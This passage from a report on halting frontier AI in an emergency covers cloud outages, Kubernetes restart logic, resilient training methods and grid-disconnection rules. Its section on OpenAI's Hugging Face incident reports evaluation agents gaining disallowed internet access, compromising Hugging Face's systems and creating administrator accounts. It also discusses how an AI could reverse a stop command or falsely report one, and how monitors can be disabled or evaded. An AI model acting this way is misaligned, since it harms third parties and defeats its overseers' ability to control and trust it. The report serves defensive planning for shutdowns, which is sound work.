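Google had a milder failure of this kind in May 2025. For 8 hours and 42 minutes, customers may have experienced delays in Google products that create, modify or delete virtual machines (Google Cloud, 2025). Deleting a virtual machine is one way to stop it, so the incident is direct evidence that a control-plane fault can slow a stop command.

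The failure of Azure Front Door on October 29, 2025 affected the data plane. Azure Front Door is a worldwide network of Microsoft servers that pass visitors' traffic on to websites and applications. InfoQ (2025) reports that a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites. A developer writing as mohitmishra786 explains in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure* that staged health checks missed the fault because the servers crashed only after passing them.

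The disruption lasted eight hours and 20 minutes, from 15:45 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to an incident notice copied in Pingoru's *Information* (2025). Microsoft's main remedy was to deploy the last working configuration, which it expected to take 30 minutes, but Front Door's servers needed hours more to recover. Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025) records that Microsoft suggested customers route visitors around Azure Front Door in the meantime, directly to their own servers. This could only work if those servers were still running, so the disruption had cut visitors off from many websites without stopping the machines behind them.

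Some faults spread more slowly than Google's did. In an earlier Azure Front Door outage, on October 9, the first customers noticed problems at 07:50 UTC and the impact peaked 85 minutes later, at 09:15, according to Azure's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025). Judging by such accidents, a deliberate stop could take anywhere from seconds to more than an hour, depending on which path the command takes.

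### When operators lose their own controls

Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021 is the best-known case of a company locking itself out of its own systems. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network linking Facebook's data centers. A bug kept an auditing tool from blocking the command, which disconnected the entire backbone. When Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centers, they withdrew their own routes, which made Facebook unreachable from the internet.

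Facebook's servers still had power during the outage, but they used less of it because they had little work to process. The company reported drops of tens of megawatts at individual data centers. Engineers could not reach the machines over the network, and many of the internal tools they would have used for the repair had also failed. The company had to send engineers to the sites, where physical security slowed their access. Service was down for about six hours.

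One mistaken command isolated most of a worldwide fleet and removed the usual means of stopping its programs. An operator who deliberately isolates a fleet in an emergency could have the same problem. It would be safer to send the stop command first or to keep a separate management network that the isolation order does not cut.

A separate network helps only if some essential tools can work without it. In its account of a December 2021 outage, AWS (2021) explains that an internal network hosts its monitoring, internal DNS, authorization services and parts of the EC2 control plane. If that network failed, AWS could simultaneously lose much of its ability to detect a problem, approve a command and carry it out.

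Customers and governments may also learn about a failure late. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the June 2025 crashes began, because the outage had taken down the system it uses for such notices. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and also failed.

### What the repairs do to an emergency stop

After these outages, the companies made it harder for one mistake to spread. Google promised to copy global data in increments, leaving time to catch errors. AWS said it would limit how much capacity an automatic health check can remove from a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Microsoft blocked configuration changes to Azure Front Door for a week. Advania's *Azure Front Door* describes two of Microsoft's later safeguards: a test stage that every change must pass before it reaches production, and servers that keep using their last good configuration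 if something goes wrong.

These new safeguards are sensible protection against accidents, but they could also slow down an emergency stop, since a command to end every copy of a model looks much like the mistakes they are meant to catch. A provider can build an exception for emergencies, but then an engineer who used it by mistake, or an intruder with the right credentials, could bring down the fleet. Requiring two people to approve the command would reduce that risk but add some delay.

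Google also said that it would make Service Control "fail open," so that requests still go through if a check breaks. AWS's virtual machines behaved similarly when their servers' leases ran out. A system that "fails closed" stops when it cannot get permission to continue, as OpenAI's Control Room does for research jobs. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed applying this principle to AI chips, which would need a valid authorization to run. If operators could not reach the chips, they could wait for the authorization to expire. But a fault in the authorization system could halt every hospital, bank or AI service that used the chips, so fail-closed designs are easier to justify for research on dangerous models than for the cloud as a whole.

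### A deliberate shutdown in July 2026

The cases so far are accidents. A cooling emergency in the Netherlands gives a rare public timeline of engineers shutting down cloud machines on purpose. On July 15, 2026, after a power disturbance upset the cooling at a data center that Google uses, Google's engineers decided to shut down the equipment still running there for VMware Engine, a service that hosts private clouds for businesses. Google Cloud (2026) gives these times, all Pacific:

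| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:30 | Engineers receive the first power alert |
| 17:05 | Network switches pass 60°C |
| 18:29 | The hall reaches 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines |
| 19:00 | Engineers begin the shutdown |
| 19:55 | All reachable servers and network devices are off |

The shutdown itself took 55 minutes, though it affected only 24 private clouds and 20 customers. That is much slower than Control Room's 35 seconds, but Google's engineers were powering off servers and network equipment and wanted to protect customers' data. They could probably have finished sooner if they had been willing to lose the data.

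Engineers began the shutdown two and a half hours after the first alert and 31 minutes after the hall crossed the safe temperature limit. The shutdown itself took less than two and a half hours. Google says it is working on better automatic triggers to shut down this service when temperatures rise quickly.

Machines must be "reachable" because a remote command cannot stop one that has lost its network connection. That night, a technician had to visit the site to recover the console servers, which engineers use to control other equipment remotely.

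### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed public account of an AI developer trying to halt its own models describes OpenAI's response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from two OpenAI publications, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation does not need to stop |
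| July 5 | After a second alert, staff take the affected internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
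| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation from running at all |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| July 23 | Staff report that all workloads using the model's family are shut down; OpenAI locks down the weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives |
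| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family and shuts it down |

The attack ended six days before the July 19 alert, so a faster stop command then could not have prevented it. The earlier alerts offered a better chance to intervene. On June 27, people received an alert, traced it to the evaluation and decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI already had some of the necessary information. In late May, a team had seen agents getting disallowed internet access, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand how significant the agents' behavior was. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

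The halt was also piecemeal. OpenAI could stop the evaluation quickly because the evaluation had a name and a list of active runs, but stopping the model was harder. Ten days after the July 19 alert, and six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down, OpenAI found another copy, a checkpoint (a version saved during training) that was handling little traffic. A barely used copy can escape notice because it doesn't stand out in usage records as a large workload does. If a developer can overlook a copy of its own internal model for six days, a complete halt across several companies would need a very good inventory of running models.

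OpenAI's responders were also repairing the controls they depended on. The agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and OpenAI then began rebuilding the cluster from scratch. While an AI system holds administrator rights, it may be able to reverse a stop command or falsely report that it worked. Responders might then have to cut power to the machines or act through another system that the AI has not entered.

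These dates come mainly from OpenAI's own account. The company hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined the agents' behavior. But Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said they could investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, which ended before the July 19 alert, so they could not check how well the shutdown worked.

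### Verification time and automatic shutdown

On August 10, Casar and other members of Congress asked OpenAI, among other things, at what point it could have halted the incident, according to his office's press release, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*. Casar's reply dates OpenAI's answer to August 31, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates it to September 2. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), citing the letter, reports that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities." OpenAI said its goal was a system of tiered responses, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

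Until then, people would decide. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, rightly points out that OpenAI's half-hour limit is for checking whether an alert is real and is not the time needed to stop an agent. The technical report sets a separate goal for the previous step, which is for OpenAI's monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.

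If both steps took all the time allowed, an hour would therefore pass before anyone gave the order. Control Room, which OpenAI announced two months after the letter, would add only 35 seconds.

For the hypothetical developer with twelve sites, the same hour applies only if its own stop system reaches every copy of the model. Suppose one leased site instead depends on a cloud control plane that has failed, as AWS's did, and no stop command gets through for five hours and 40 minutes. A complete halt would then take six hours and 40 minutes, even if the other eleven sites stopped immediately. The developer would do better to phone the company that runs the site and ask it to cut power to the racks.

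An automatic shutdown does not have to wait for a person, but it also acts on false alarms. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would stop ten harmless tasks each day. The company could easily tolerate that, but not ten false shutdowns of a service with a billion users. This is a good reason for the tiers in OpenAI's plan. Software can stop a single task on weak evidence, while halting the whole fleet should require stronger evidence or human approval. OpenAI also planned a compromise in which software ends an evaluation if the people it has paged do not respond within a short period.

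Commercial tools already offer some of these tiers. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims, according to Axios, that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Goryachev notes that a business that builds an agent on another company's model can take the agent offline but has no control over the model itself.

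In his reply to OpenAI's answer, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had still not confirmed or denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. An automatic shutdown system that depends on a monitor does nothing while the monitor is off. A working monitor can also have weaknesses. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic had fixed only some of them.

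## Why cloud workloads restart elsewhere

Another problem with the unplugging argument is that cloud engineers work hard to make sure interrupted work resumes somewhere else. Disks fail and construction crews cut cables, so engineers build services that treat the loss of a machine, or of a whole building, as a fault to repair automatically. The repair software usually cannot distinguish a fault from a deliberate shutdown.

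Companies set two targets for these repairs. The recovery time objective is the longest they will accept between an interruption and the return of service. The recovery point objective is how much recent work they will accept losing, measured in time. A bank that copies its records to another city every ten minutes, and needs an hour to start its programs there, can meet a recovery point objective of ten minutes and a recovery time objective of one hour. If someone shuts down a site in an emergency and changes nothing else, its workloads will stop for about as long as the recovery takes.

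### How the repair works

The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares controllers to a thermostat. An engineer declares how many copies of a program should run, and the controllers keep starting or stopping copies to match that number. According to the *ReplicaSet* page, the controller that maintains a group of identical copies replaces any that someone deletes or that are lost when a machine fails.

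When a machine or building goes dark, recovery usually follows this sequence:

1. Health checks fail. Monitoring software regularly sends each copy a test request and treats the copy as dead after several missed answers.
2. The load balancer sends new requests to the copies that still respond.
3. Controllers start replacement copies on machines with free capacity. By default, Kubernetes waits about five minutes after losing contact with a machine, in case it comes back.
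4. The new copies load their data from replicated storage, which keeps duplicates in several buildings or regions.
5. If the surviving copies have too much work, an autoscaler raises the number that should be running, up to a limit the customer has set.

Redirecting users can be very fast. Google's *Managing Load* explains that the company's global load balancer gives a service a single internet address, and the network carries each user's traffic to the closest site that offers the service. With the older method, DNS directs users to a particular site, and if that site fails, they may keep trying it until their devices fetch a new record.

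Starting a large model at another site takes longer if its weights must first be copied there. Copying the 405-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about 11 minutes at 5 gigabits per second, or 27 minutes at 2. A developer that already stores the weights at every site avoids this delay.

A Kubernetes cluster usually runs in one region, so its controllers cannot move work to another continent. If a whole region fails, recovery depends on copies already running elsewhere or on additional software that manages several clusters.

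Cutting the network between some servers and their controllers can increase the number of running copies of a workload. If the servers still have power, the controllers may start replacements while the originals keep computing.

### Stopping a machine, draining a site and deleting the instruction

Switching off a machine does not change the declared number of copies, so the controllers replace the copies that were running on it. Kubernetes also starts a new copy when an engineer takes a suspicious one out of its group to examine it, unless the engineer lowers the declared number too.

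Draining is the orderly way to empty a machine or a site before maintenance. Kubernetes' *kubectl drain* describes a command that marks a machine as closed to new work and then evicts the copies of programs running on it. Their controllers start replacements elsewhere. Customers can also set a disruption budget, a minimum number of copies that must stay healthy. Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node* gives the example of a program with three copies and a minimum of two. Kubernetes evicts one copy and blocks further evictions until three are healthy again. A drain therefore protects the workload from the shutdown, but it can stall if no other machine has room for the replacements.

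Only deleting the declared state, or setting the declared number of copies to zero, removes the instruction to restart. By default, deleting the declared state also ends the running copies. But Kubernetes has an "orphan" option that leaves them running without a controller, and any controller created later with matching settings will adopt them. The operator also has to delete the right record, because the one that sets the number of copies often belongs to a higher-level record, called a Deployment, which recreates it if it is deleted.

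Partial reductions can fail too. If an autoscaler has a minimum of three copies and an engineer cuts the number to one, the autoscaler raises it back to three. Setting the number to zero suspends the autoscaler.

The declared state inside a cluster may itself be a copy. Many companies keep the master version in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, and use a tool such as Argo CD to apply it to their clusters. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes an optional "self-heal" setting that reverses changes made directly in the cluster, with a default delay of five seconds. With this setting on, an engineer who stopped a workload in the cluster but not in Git could see it restart almost at once.

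If an operator deletes the workload only from Git, Argo CD leaves it running by default to protect customers from mistakes. Customers can turn on automatic deletion, but a second safeguard stops it from deleting every resource in an application unless they allow that too. An operator who wants a workload gone therefore has to check both Git and the cluster.

### What happens to users when the campus goes dark

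Each copy of a served model runs on its own chips with its own weights and handles its own stream of requests, so it doesn't depend on copies in other buildings. In the hypothetical case, losing the 300 MW campus would therefore leave the eleven leased sites running, but with many more requests to handle.

Suppose users' requests normally take up 60 percent of the developer's total capacity, or 279 of 465 MW. Without the campus, 165 MW remains, so the share of requests the developer can still serve is

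$$\frac{165}{279} \approx 59\%$$

The table compares this with other losses, assuming that any site can answer any request.

| Sites lost | Capacity left | Share of requests the rest can serve | Load on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leased site | 450 MW | 100% | 62% of capacity |
| All eleven leased sites | 300 MW | 100% | 93% of capacity |
| The campus | 165 MW | 59% | 169% of capacity |
| The campus and ten leased sites | 15 MW | 5% | 1,860% of capacity |

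Users would not notice the loss of one leased site and might not notice the loss of all eleven. To keep serving users normally after losing the campus, the developer would have to keep demand below 165 MW, leaving almost two-thirds of its hardware idle on a normal day.

The effect of a 169 percent load depends on how the sites handle the excess. If they immediately reject the requests they have no room for, they can keep answering the other 59 percent. They could also answer more people by switching to a smaller model. In both cases the service gets worse but remains stable.

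If the sites accept everything, the overload can spread. O'Reilly's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from a book by Google engineers, describes a cluster that handles 1,000 requests per second until another cluster fails and raises its load to 1,200. Its servers run out of resources and begin to crash or miss deadlines, and the rate of successful answers falls well below 1,000. The load balancer then sends requests to other clusters, which may overload in turn. According to Google's online edition, this can take as little as a couple of minutes because load balancers and schedulers act so quickly.

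Retries make the overload worse. In the hypothetical case, the sites cannot serve 114 MW of the demand. If every user who gets an error retries immediately, the load rises from 279 to 393 MW, about 2.4 times what the sites can handle.

An operator trying to halt the model should not rely on either outcome. If the sites reject 41 percent of requests at random, an agent that tries each request up to five times will get an answer about 99 percent of the time. A spreading overload might take the whole service down, but the controllers would keep restarting the crashed copies, which could recover once enough users stopped retrying.

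### Training runs stop together and resume from a checkpoint

Training usually ties machines together much more tightly. In a synchronous run, the chips each process some data, combine their results and then begin the next step together. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that synchronous training at Meta requires all the graphics processing units (GPUs) to be healthy at the same time. If one fails, the others stop, and the run restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the other information needed to continue.

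Cutting power to one building would stop a synchronous run in every building it uses. But engineers are well prepared to restart it, because failures are routine. Salpekar and colleagues report that a run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover. That leaves as little as 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 percent.

In their improved system, the GPUs write a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps. A step takes about 20 seconds, so losing the entire run would mean redoing at most about 33 minutes of work. After an emergency shutdown, anyone with access to the checkpoint and enough chips could resume training from there.

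Several companies have automated the restart. Meta keeps a few spare GPUs ready because requesting replacements from its cloud could take up to five minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that detects faulty machines, isolates them and replaces them with warm backups. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) applies similar methods to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Its system preserves the progress of unfinished attempts when a machine fails. If an operator abruptly switched off a machine in such a run without canceling the job, the software would probably treat the shutdown as another failure and resume those attempts.

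More recently, researchers have tried to avoid stopping the run at all. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each containing a full copy of the model. If one group fails, the others keep training, and the failed group later copies the current state from a healthy one. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80 percent. The evidence that the method does not reduce model quality comes from much smaller tests, with 256 GPUs.

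Meta's groups occupy different buildings, but the buildings are close together. Halting one building would no longer stop the run, while halting the whole campus still would. Google DeepMind has a method for sites that are far apart, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, explain in detail:

1. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model on its own data.
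2. The learners regularly send pieces of their models to a central program, the synchronizer.
3. The synchronizer combines the pieces it has received and sends the result back. It can proceed with a contribution from only one learner.
4. If a learner disappears, the others continue. If it returns, it copies the current state from another learner and rejoins.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, assuming that each chip failed once a year on average. With eight learners, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run that could shrink to exclude failed chips. The team also found that using spare capacity from distant sites to go from 4 learners to 16 for part of a run shortened training by 38 percent.

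The experiments in their paper used models with up to 9 billion weights. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the announcement of the work, Douillard (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This demonstrates training over long distances, but the model was tiny by current standards. Salpekar and colleagues mention one with two trillion weights, more than 160 times as many.

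If the method works for frontier models, shutting down one of four equal sites would reduce the training rate by about a quarter instead of stopping the run. The software could make up the loss with spare chips at a fifth site. Halting the synchronizer would not be enough either, because the learners never wait for it and each site would probably keep training its own version of the model.

Microsoft is building physical infrastructure that could support this kind of training. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a dedicated optical network connects its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with older AI supercomputers, and the company can allocate work among them dynamically. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job." Connecting the sites does not by itself let a job survive the loss of one. A synchronous run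 spread across Wisconsin and Georgia would stop if either site went offline, so an emergency planner would learn more from the training method than from the number of sites.

### When failover fails

Failover often works worse in practice than planned, which is the best argument that a shutdown would keep workloads offline. One reason is that a backup site may have a hidden dependency on a database or sign-in service at the site that failed. During the AWS outage of October 2025, a customer who needed new virtual machines in the affected region would have had trouble getting them for 14 hours.

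Another reason is that companies cannot easily rehearse the loss of a very large site. Salpekar and colleagues considered regular tests on 100,000 GPUs impractical, so they built a tool that simulates such a run on ordinary processors. They found that the step in which groups agree on which are healthy took 9 seconds at full scale, and they cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was available. A company that has not tested at that scale might discover such problems only during an emergency.

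Spare AI chips are also scarce, and leaving them idle is expensive. *MeCeFO* (2025) notes that duplicating training work across several devices significantly lowers effective use of the chips even when nothing fails.

These problems matter most for training. A developer that lost a 300 MW campus would struggle to find another where it could continue a frontier training run, even with a perfect checkpoint. They matter much less for a dangerous model already running elsewhere. A failover that left 41 percent of requests unanswered would be a serious failure for the developer's customers, but thousands of copies of the model could still be running. Planners also can't rely on hidden dependencies to halt a model, because operators tend to learn about them when something breaks.

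### The order of a stop that holds

An authorized operator who wants a halt to last has to deal with the repair software before the machines. With a working control plane, a sensible order is:

1. If the system is causing harm right now, block its outgoing traffic, but keep the management network open.
2. Suspend everything that could restart the work: autoscalers, automatic syncing from Git, failover rules and automatic recovery of training jobs.
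3. Set the declared number of copies to zero in the master version and in every cluster, and cancel training jobs.
4. End the running copies, then search for orphans and for machines that have stopped reporting.
5. Withdraw access to the weights and checkpoints in every region where storage holds a duplicate. Investigators will need these files, so it is better to lock them than to delete them.
6. Power off the machines or sites, if the emergency still requires it.

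The hypothetical developer may be able to carry out the second and third steps for all twelve sites from one Git repository. But the three companies that run the leased sites may have their own failover software, so the developer also has to ask them to suspend it.

Cutting the power first can undermine the halt. Load balancers send requests to other sites, where autoscalers may add copies of the model. Kubernetes also stores the declared state on disk, so it survives the outage. When power returns, the controllers read the old number of copies and start the model again.

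In some cases, such as when the control plane has failed or the AI system has gained administrator rights, operators would have to cut power at every site at nearly the same time. Before restarting the other machines, they would have to restart the controllers on an isolated network and delete the instruction to run the model.

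## Cutting the electricity supply from the grid

If the companies running a dangerous system can't or won't stop it, a utility can disconnect the data center from the grid without help from anyone inside. In 2025 Texas gave its grid operator and utilities new powers to do this, nicknamed the "kill switch," according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

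A utility can cut power fast, which supports the premise that someone can stop the hardware quickly. But the Texas law and similar measures elsewhere exist to protect the grid from electricity shortages. They reduce the power a data center draws from the grid, so a site with its own power supply can comply and keep computing.

### Who opens the breaker

A grid operator keeps electricity supply and demand in balance across a region. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does this for most of Texas, and PJM Interconnection does it for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. Utilities, rather than grid operators, usually own the power lines, along with many of the substations. Utility staff work around the clock in control rooms, where they open and close the high-voltage breakers remotely.

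In a severe shortage, an instruction to disconnect customers usually travels like this:

1. The grid operator works out how many megawatts of demand have to go and gives each utility a share.
2. Each utility's control room chooses which circuits to switch off, following a plan it prepared in advance. Texas utilities file these plans with the state's Public Utility Commission, which may check afterwards whether they followed them, under the Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*.
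3. A utility operator sends a command to the breaker, which opens in less than a tenth of a second.
4. The utility confirms the drop in demand from its meters and leaves the breaker open until the grid operator allows it to reconnect the customer.

Cutting the supply from the grid is firm load shed, the last step in a grid emergency. Utilities prepare for it, so the staff, communication lines and chain of command already exist, and deciding to cut the power takes longer than switching it off.

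Before disconnecting customers, grid operators try to get them to reduce demand. In a demand response program, a customer agrees, usually for payment, to draw less power when the grid operator asks. The data center's staff reduce the load themselves, for example by postponing training jobs, moving work to another region or starting the generators. Because this requires the customer's cooperation, it would be of little use against a company that refuses to stop a dangerous system. A utility can disconnect a data center without its cooperation, but it controls only the power that comes from off site.

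### Texas Senate Bill 6

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of Texan households lost power for days and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept their power. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, is partly meant to prevent a repeat. It contains a disconnection rule, the authority to order backup generators turned on, and a voluntary program. Short news reports can make all three sound like the same "kill switch".

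The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026) requires each utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage to have a protocol for curtailing that customer during firm load shed, and to ensure any necessary equipment is in place before the customer connects. The rule covers only connections made after December 31, 2025. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

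Accounts differ on how large a customer must be for the law's disconnection rule to apply. Utility Dive reports a threshold of 75 MW. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* describes the rule as covering all non-critical loads served at transmission voltage. The sentence that creates the duty mentions voltage but not size, which favors Butler Snow's reading. In October 2025, however, the commission's chairman preferred to use 75 MW until the rules were final, according to Inside Climate News. The commission may lower the law's general 75 MW threshold for large loads.

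The authority over backup generators applies to large loads whose on-site backup can serve at least half of their demand and does not export to the grid. ERCOT must first use up its market services, except those that respond automatically to changes in grid frequency. It may then direct the utility to make the customer "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load," in the words of the Texas Legislature. McGuireWoods' *Texas Senate Bill 6 Significantly Expands Regulatory Oversight Over Large Loads* adds that ERCOT must give reasonable notice. A data center can therefore comply by starting its generators, without stopping any programs.

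In the voluntary program, ERCOT pays loads of 75 MW or more to reduce their demand or switch to backup generation, and gives them at least 24 hours' notice. Data center developers lobbied for the same notice before ERCOT could cut their grid power in an emergency. This notice would help operators protect their equipment, but it would make the shutoff almost useless against an AI system that is already doing damage.

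The commission has been writing the detailed rules in several proceedings. In October 2025 it planned to have a proposal on emergency disconnection ready in February 2026. By July 2026 it had settled the standard conditions for data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant, and was applying them to individual projects. It is less clear whether the disconnection rules for other large loads are final.

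### The Crusoe order

On July 24, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) set conditions for Crusoe Load Two, a planned 260 MW AI data center in Armstrong County. Crusoe, the company behind the Stargate site in Abilene, was developing it with Google. The data center would share a grid connection with the Goodnight wind farm, which can produce up to 265.5 MW, and with Crusoe Load One, a neighboring 265 MW data center. Crusoe Load One already had to be able to curtail within 30 minutes in an emergency. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains the case.

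ERCOT wanted the same condition for Load Two, which would bring the total obligation to 525.5 MW. The companies objected that this was double-counting, since the wind farm could supply only about half that amount. ERCOT replied that developers could otherwise pair a huge data center with a small generator and leave most of the demand outside its control. The commission agreed with ERCOT, reasoning that if Load One switched off and Load Two did not, Load Two would use the wind farm's output and no extra electricity would reach the grid.

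Under the order, Load Two must disconnect fully from the ERCOT system, without compensation, within 30 minutes of an instruction during a transmission emergency. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' advance notice "when practicable." The conditions also bind any future owner, so they still applied after Crusoe transferred the project to Ensign Infrastructure in March 2026. The companies must return to the commission in three to five years to ask whether the conditions should continue.

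Crusoe argued that 30-minute shutdowns would damage hardware across its server clusters and could destroy data. The commission answered that the grid's needs came first and that the companies had voluntarily accepted such risks in exchange for a faster connection. It did not need to decide whether the damage would occur, so its order is poor evidence on that question. A training run should lose little data, because 30 minutes is normally enough to save a checkpoint. The limit may be harder to meet for a general cloud service, because Google's small shutdown in the Netherlands took 55 minutes.

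The order comes close to what an emergency planner would want, because it sets a firm time limit, allows no refusal and applies to a large AI data center. But during the emergency the wind farm has to make its output available to ERCOT, while the data center only has to stop using the grid. The wider site also has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction. The phase in this case would connect only to the wind farm, but if the owners later connected the gas plant too, it would be large enough to run both data centers while they complied with the order.

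White & Case suggests that 30-minute shutdowns could indirectly encourage long-lasting energy storage and self-contained power systems. Rules that make data centers disconnect from the grid more readily may therefore also make them better able to run without it.

### Federal rules for the other grids

Texas can pass a law like Senate Bill 6 because ERCOT's grid lies within one state and is largely outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In most of the country, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, while states regulate retail service, including which customers a utility cuts off first.

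FERC has mainly approached the problem through the terms on which data centers buy grid service. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to create new options for large loads located beside a power plant. Morton (2026), in *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*, describes FERC's example of a 1,000 MW load that gets 900 MW from the adjacent plant and buys only 100 MW of firm service from the grid. PJM would plan for only that 100 MW, so the site would need a protection system to keep it from drawing more. If the plant failed, the site would have to shed up to 900 MW of demand or find another source.

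Other options are non-firm, meaning the customer accepts interruption. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, PJM would offer permanent non-firm service only when transmission capacity was available and the grid was not in an emergency. An interim version lets a data center connect before the utility finishes the upgrades needed for full service.

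On June 18, 2026, FERC largely upheld the December order and addressed how PJM would enforce these limits. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reports that customers on the new services must install control or protection systems, because FERC thought penalties alone might not ensure compliance. FERC rejected PJM's proposal to end a customer's service after a single failure and told PJM to end it after a second failure instead. The customer could still buy ordinary firm service once any necessary upgrades were complete.

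PJM's latest proposal would require customers on the new services to show that they can cut their grid use within five minutes of an instruction, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A first failure would lead to a 120-day suspension. This standard is demanding, but meeting it depends on the customer's equipment, and it applies only to customers who choose these services. PJM wants several of its changes to take effect in March 2027 and others later.

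Also on June 18, FERC told PJM and five other grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large loads, defined as those of at least 50 MW connecting above 69,000 volts. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* lists the equipment FERC expects utilities to require at the customer's expense, including devices to measure the load in real time and disconnect it remotely. By December all six operators had responded, with different regional schemes. The Southwest Power Pool, for example, proposed a service that would cut participating customers' grid use to zero whenever the local price of electricity exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour, regardless of how those customers used their computers.

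Another change could come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. In 2026 a NERC task force recommended that data centers and other large loads register with it. According to Utility Dive, FERC commissioner Judy Chang said registration would begin to require them to follow reliability standards. Those standards might make a data center harder to disconnect by accident, since grid operators also worry about large loads suddenly leaving the grid, as a group of data centers in Virginia did in 2024.

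### FERC's rejection of PJM's plan

PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, which secured power plants and other resources for 2028 and 2029, fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM therefore proposed letting new large loads, such as data centers, connect without bringing matching new supply if they agreed to be curtailed in the lead-up to a grid emergency.

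FERC rejected that plan on October 9, 2026. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* quotes FERC's finding that some provisions "appear to dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." FERC also objected that PJM would place obligations directly on retail customers and, in effect, set a retail rate. It concluded that the plan would intrude on state authority and appeared to discriminate against large loads.

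FERC objected to a regional grid operator choosing among retail customers, but its decision does not prevent data centers from losing power before other customers. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that FERC commissioner David Rosner thought data centers without critical functions should lose power first, but wanted state regulators to write the rules. PJM can also still offer non-firm transmission service under the June order.

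An emergency order aimed at AI would face the same division of authority if it relied on PJM's existing rules. PJM covers so many states that a request to cut off particular data centers could involve several state regulators, who might give the utilities different answers. Congress could change this by passing a law, but a grid operator could not change it by rewriting its tariff.

FERC approved PJM's registry of large loads, which covers sites of 50 MW or more and records their location, power supply and expected growth. In an AI emergency, responders could use the registry to find which utility serves a given address. Like a chip registry, it would not show which models were running there.

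### Curtailment with the computers on

The measures in Texas and PJM differ in legal basis and speed, but each leaves a data center with some way to keep running.

| Measure | Trigger | Time allowed | Power the site could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
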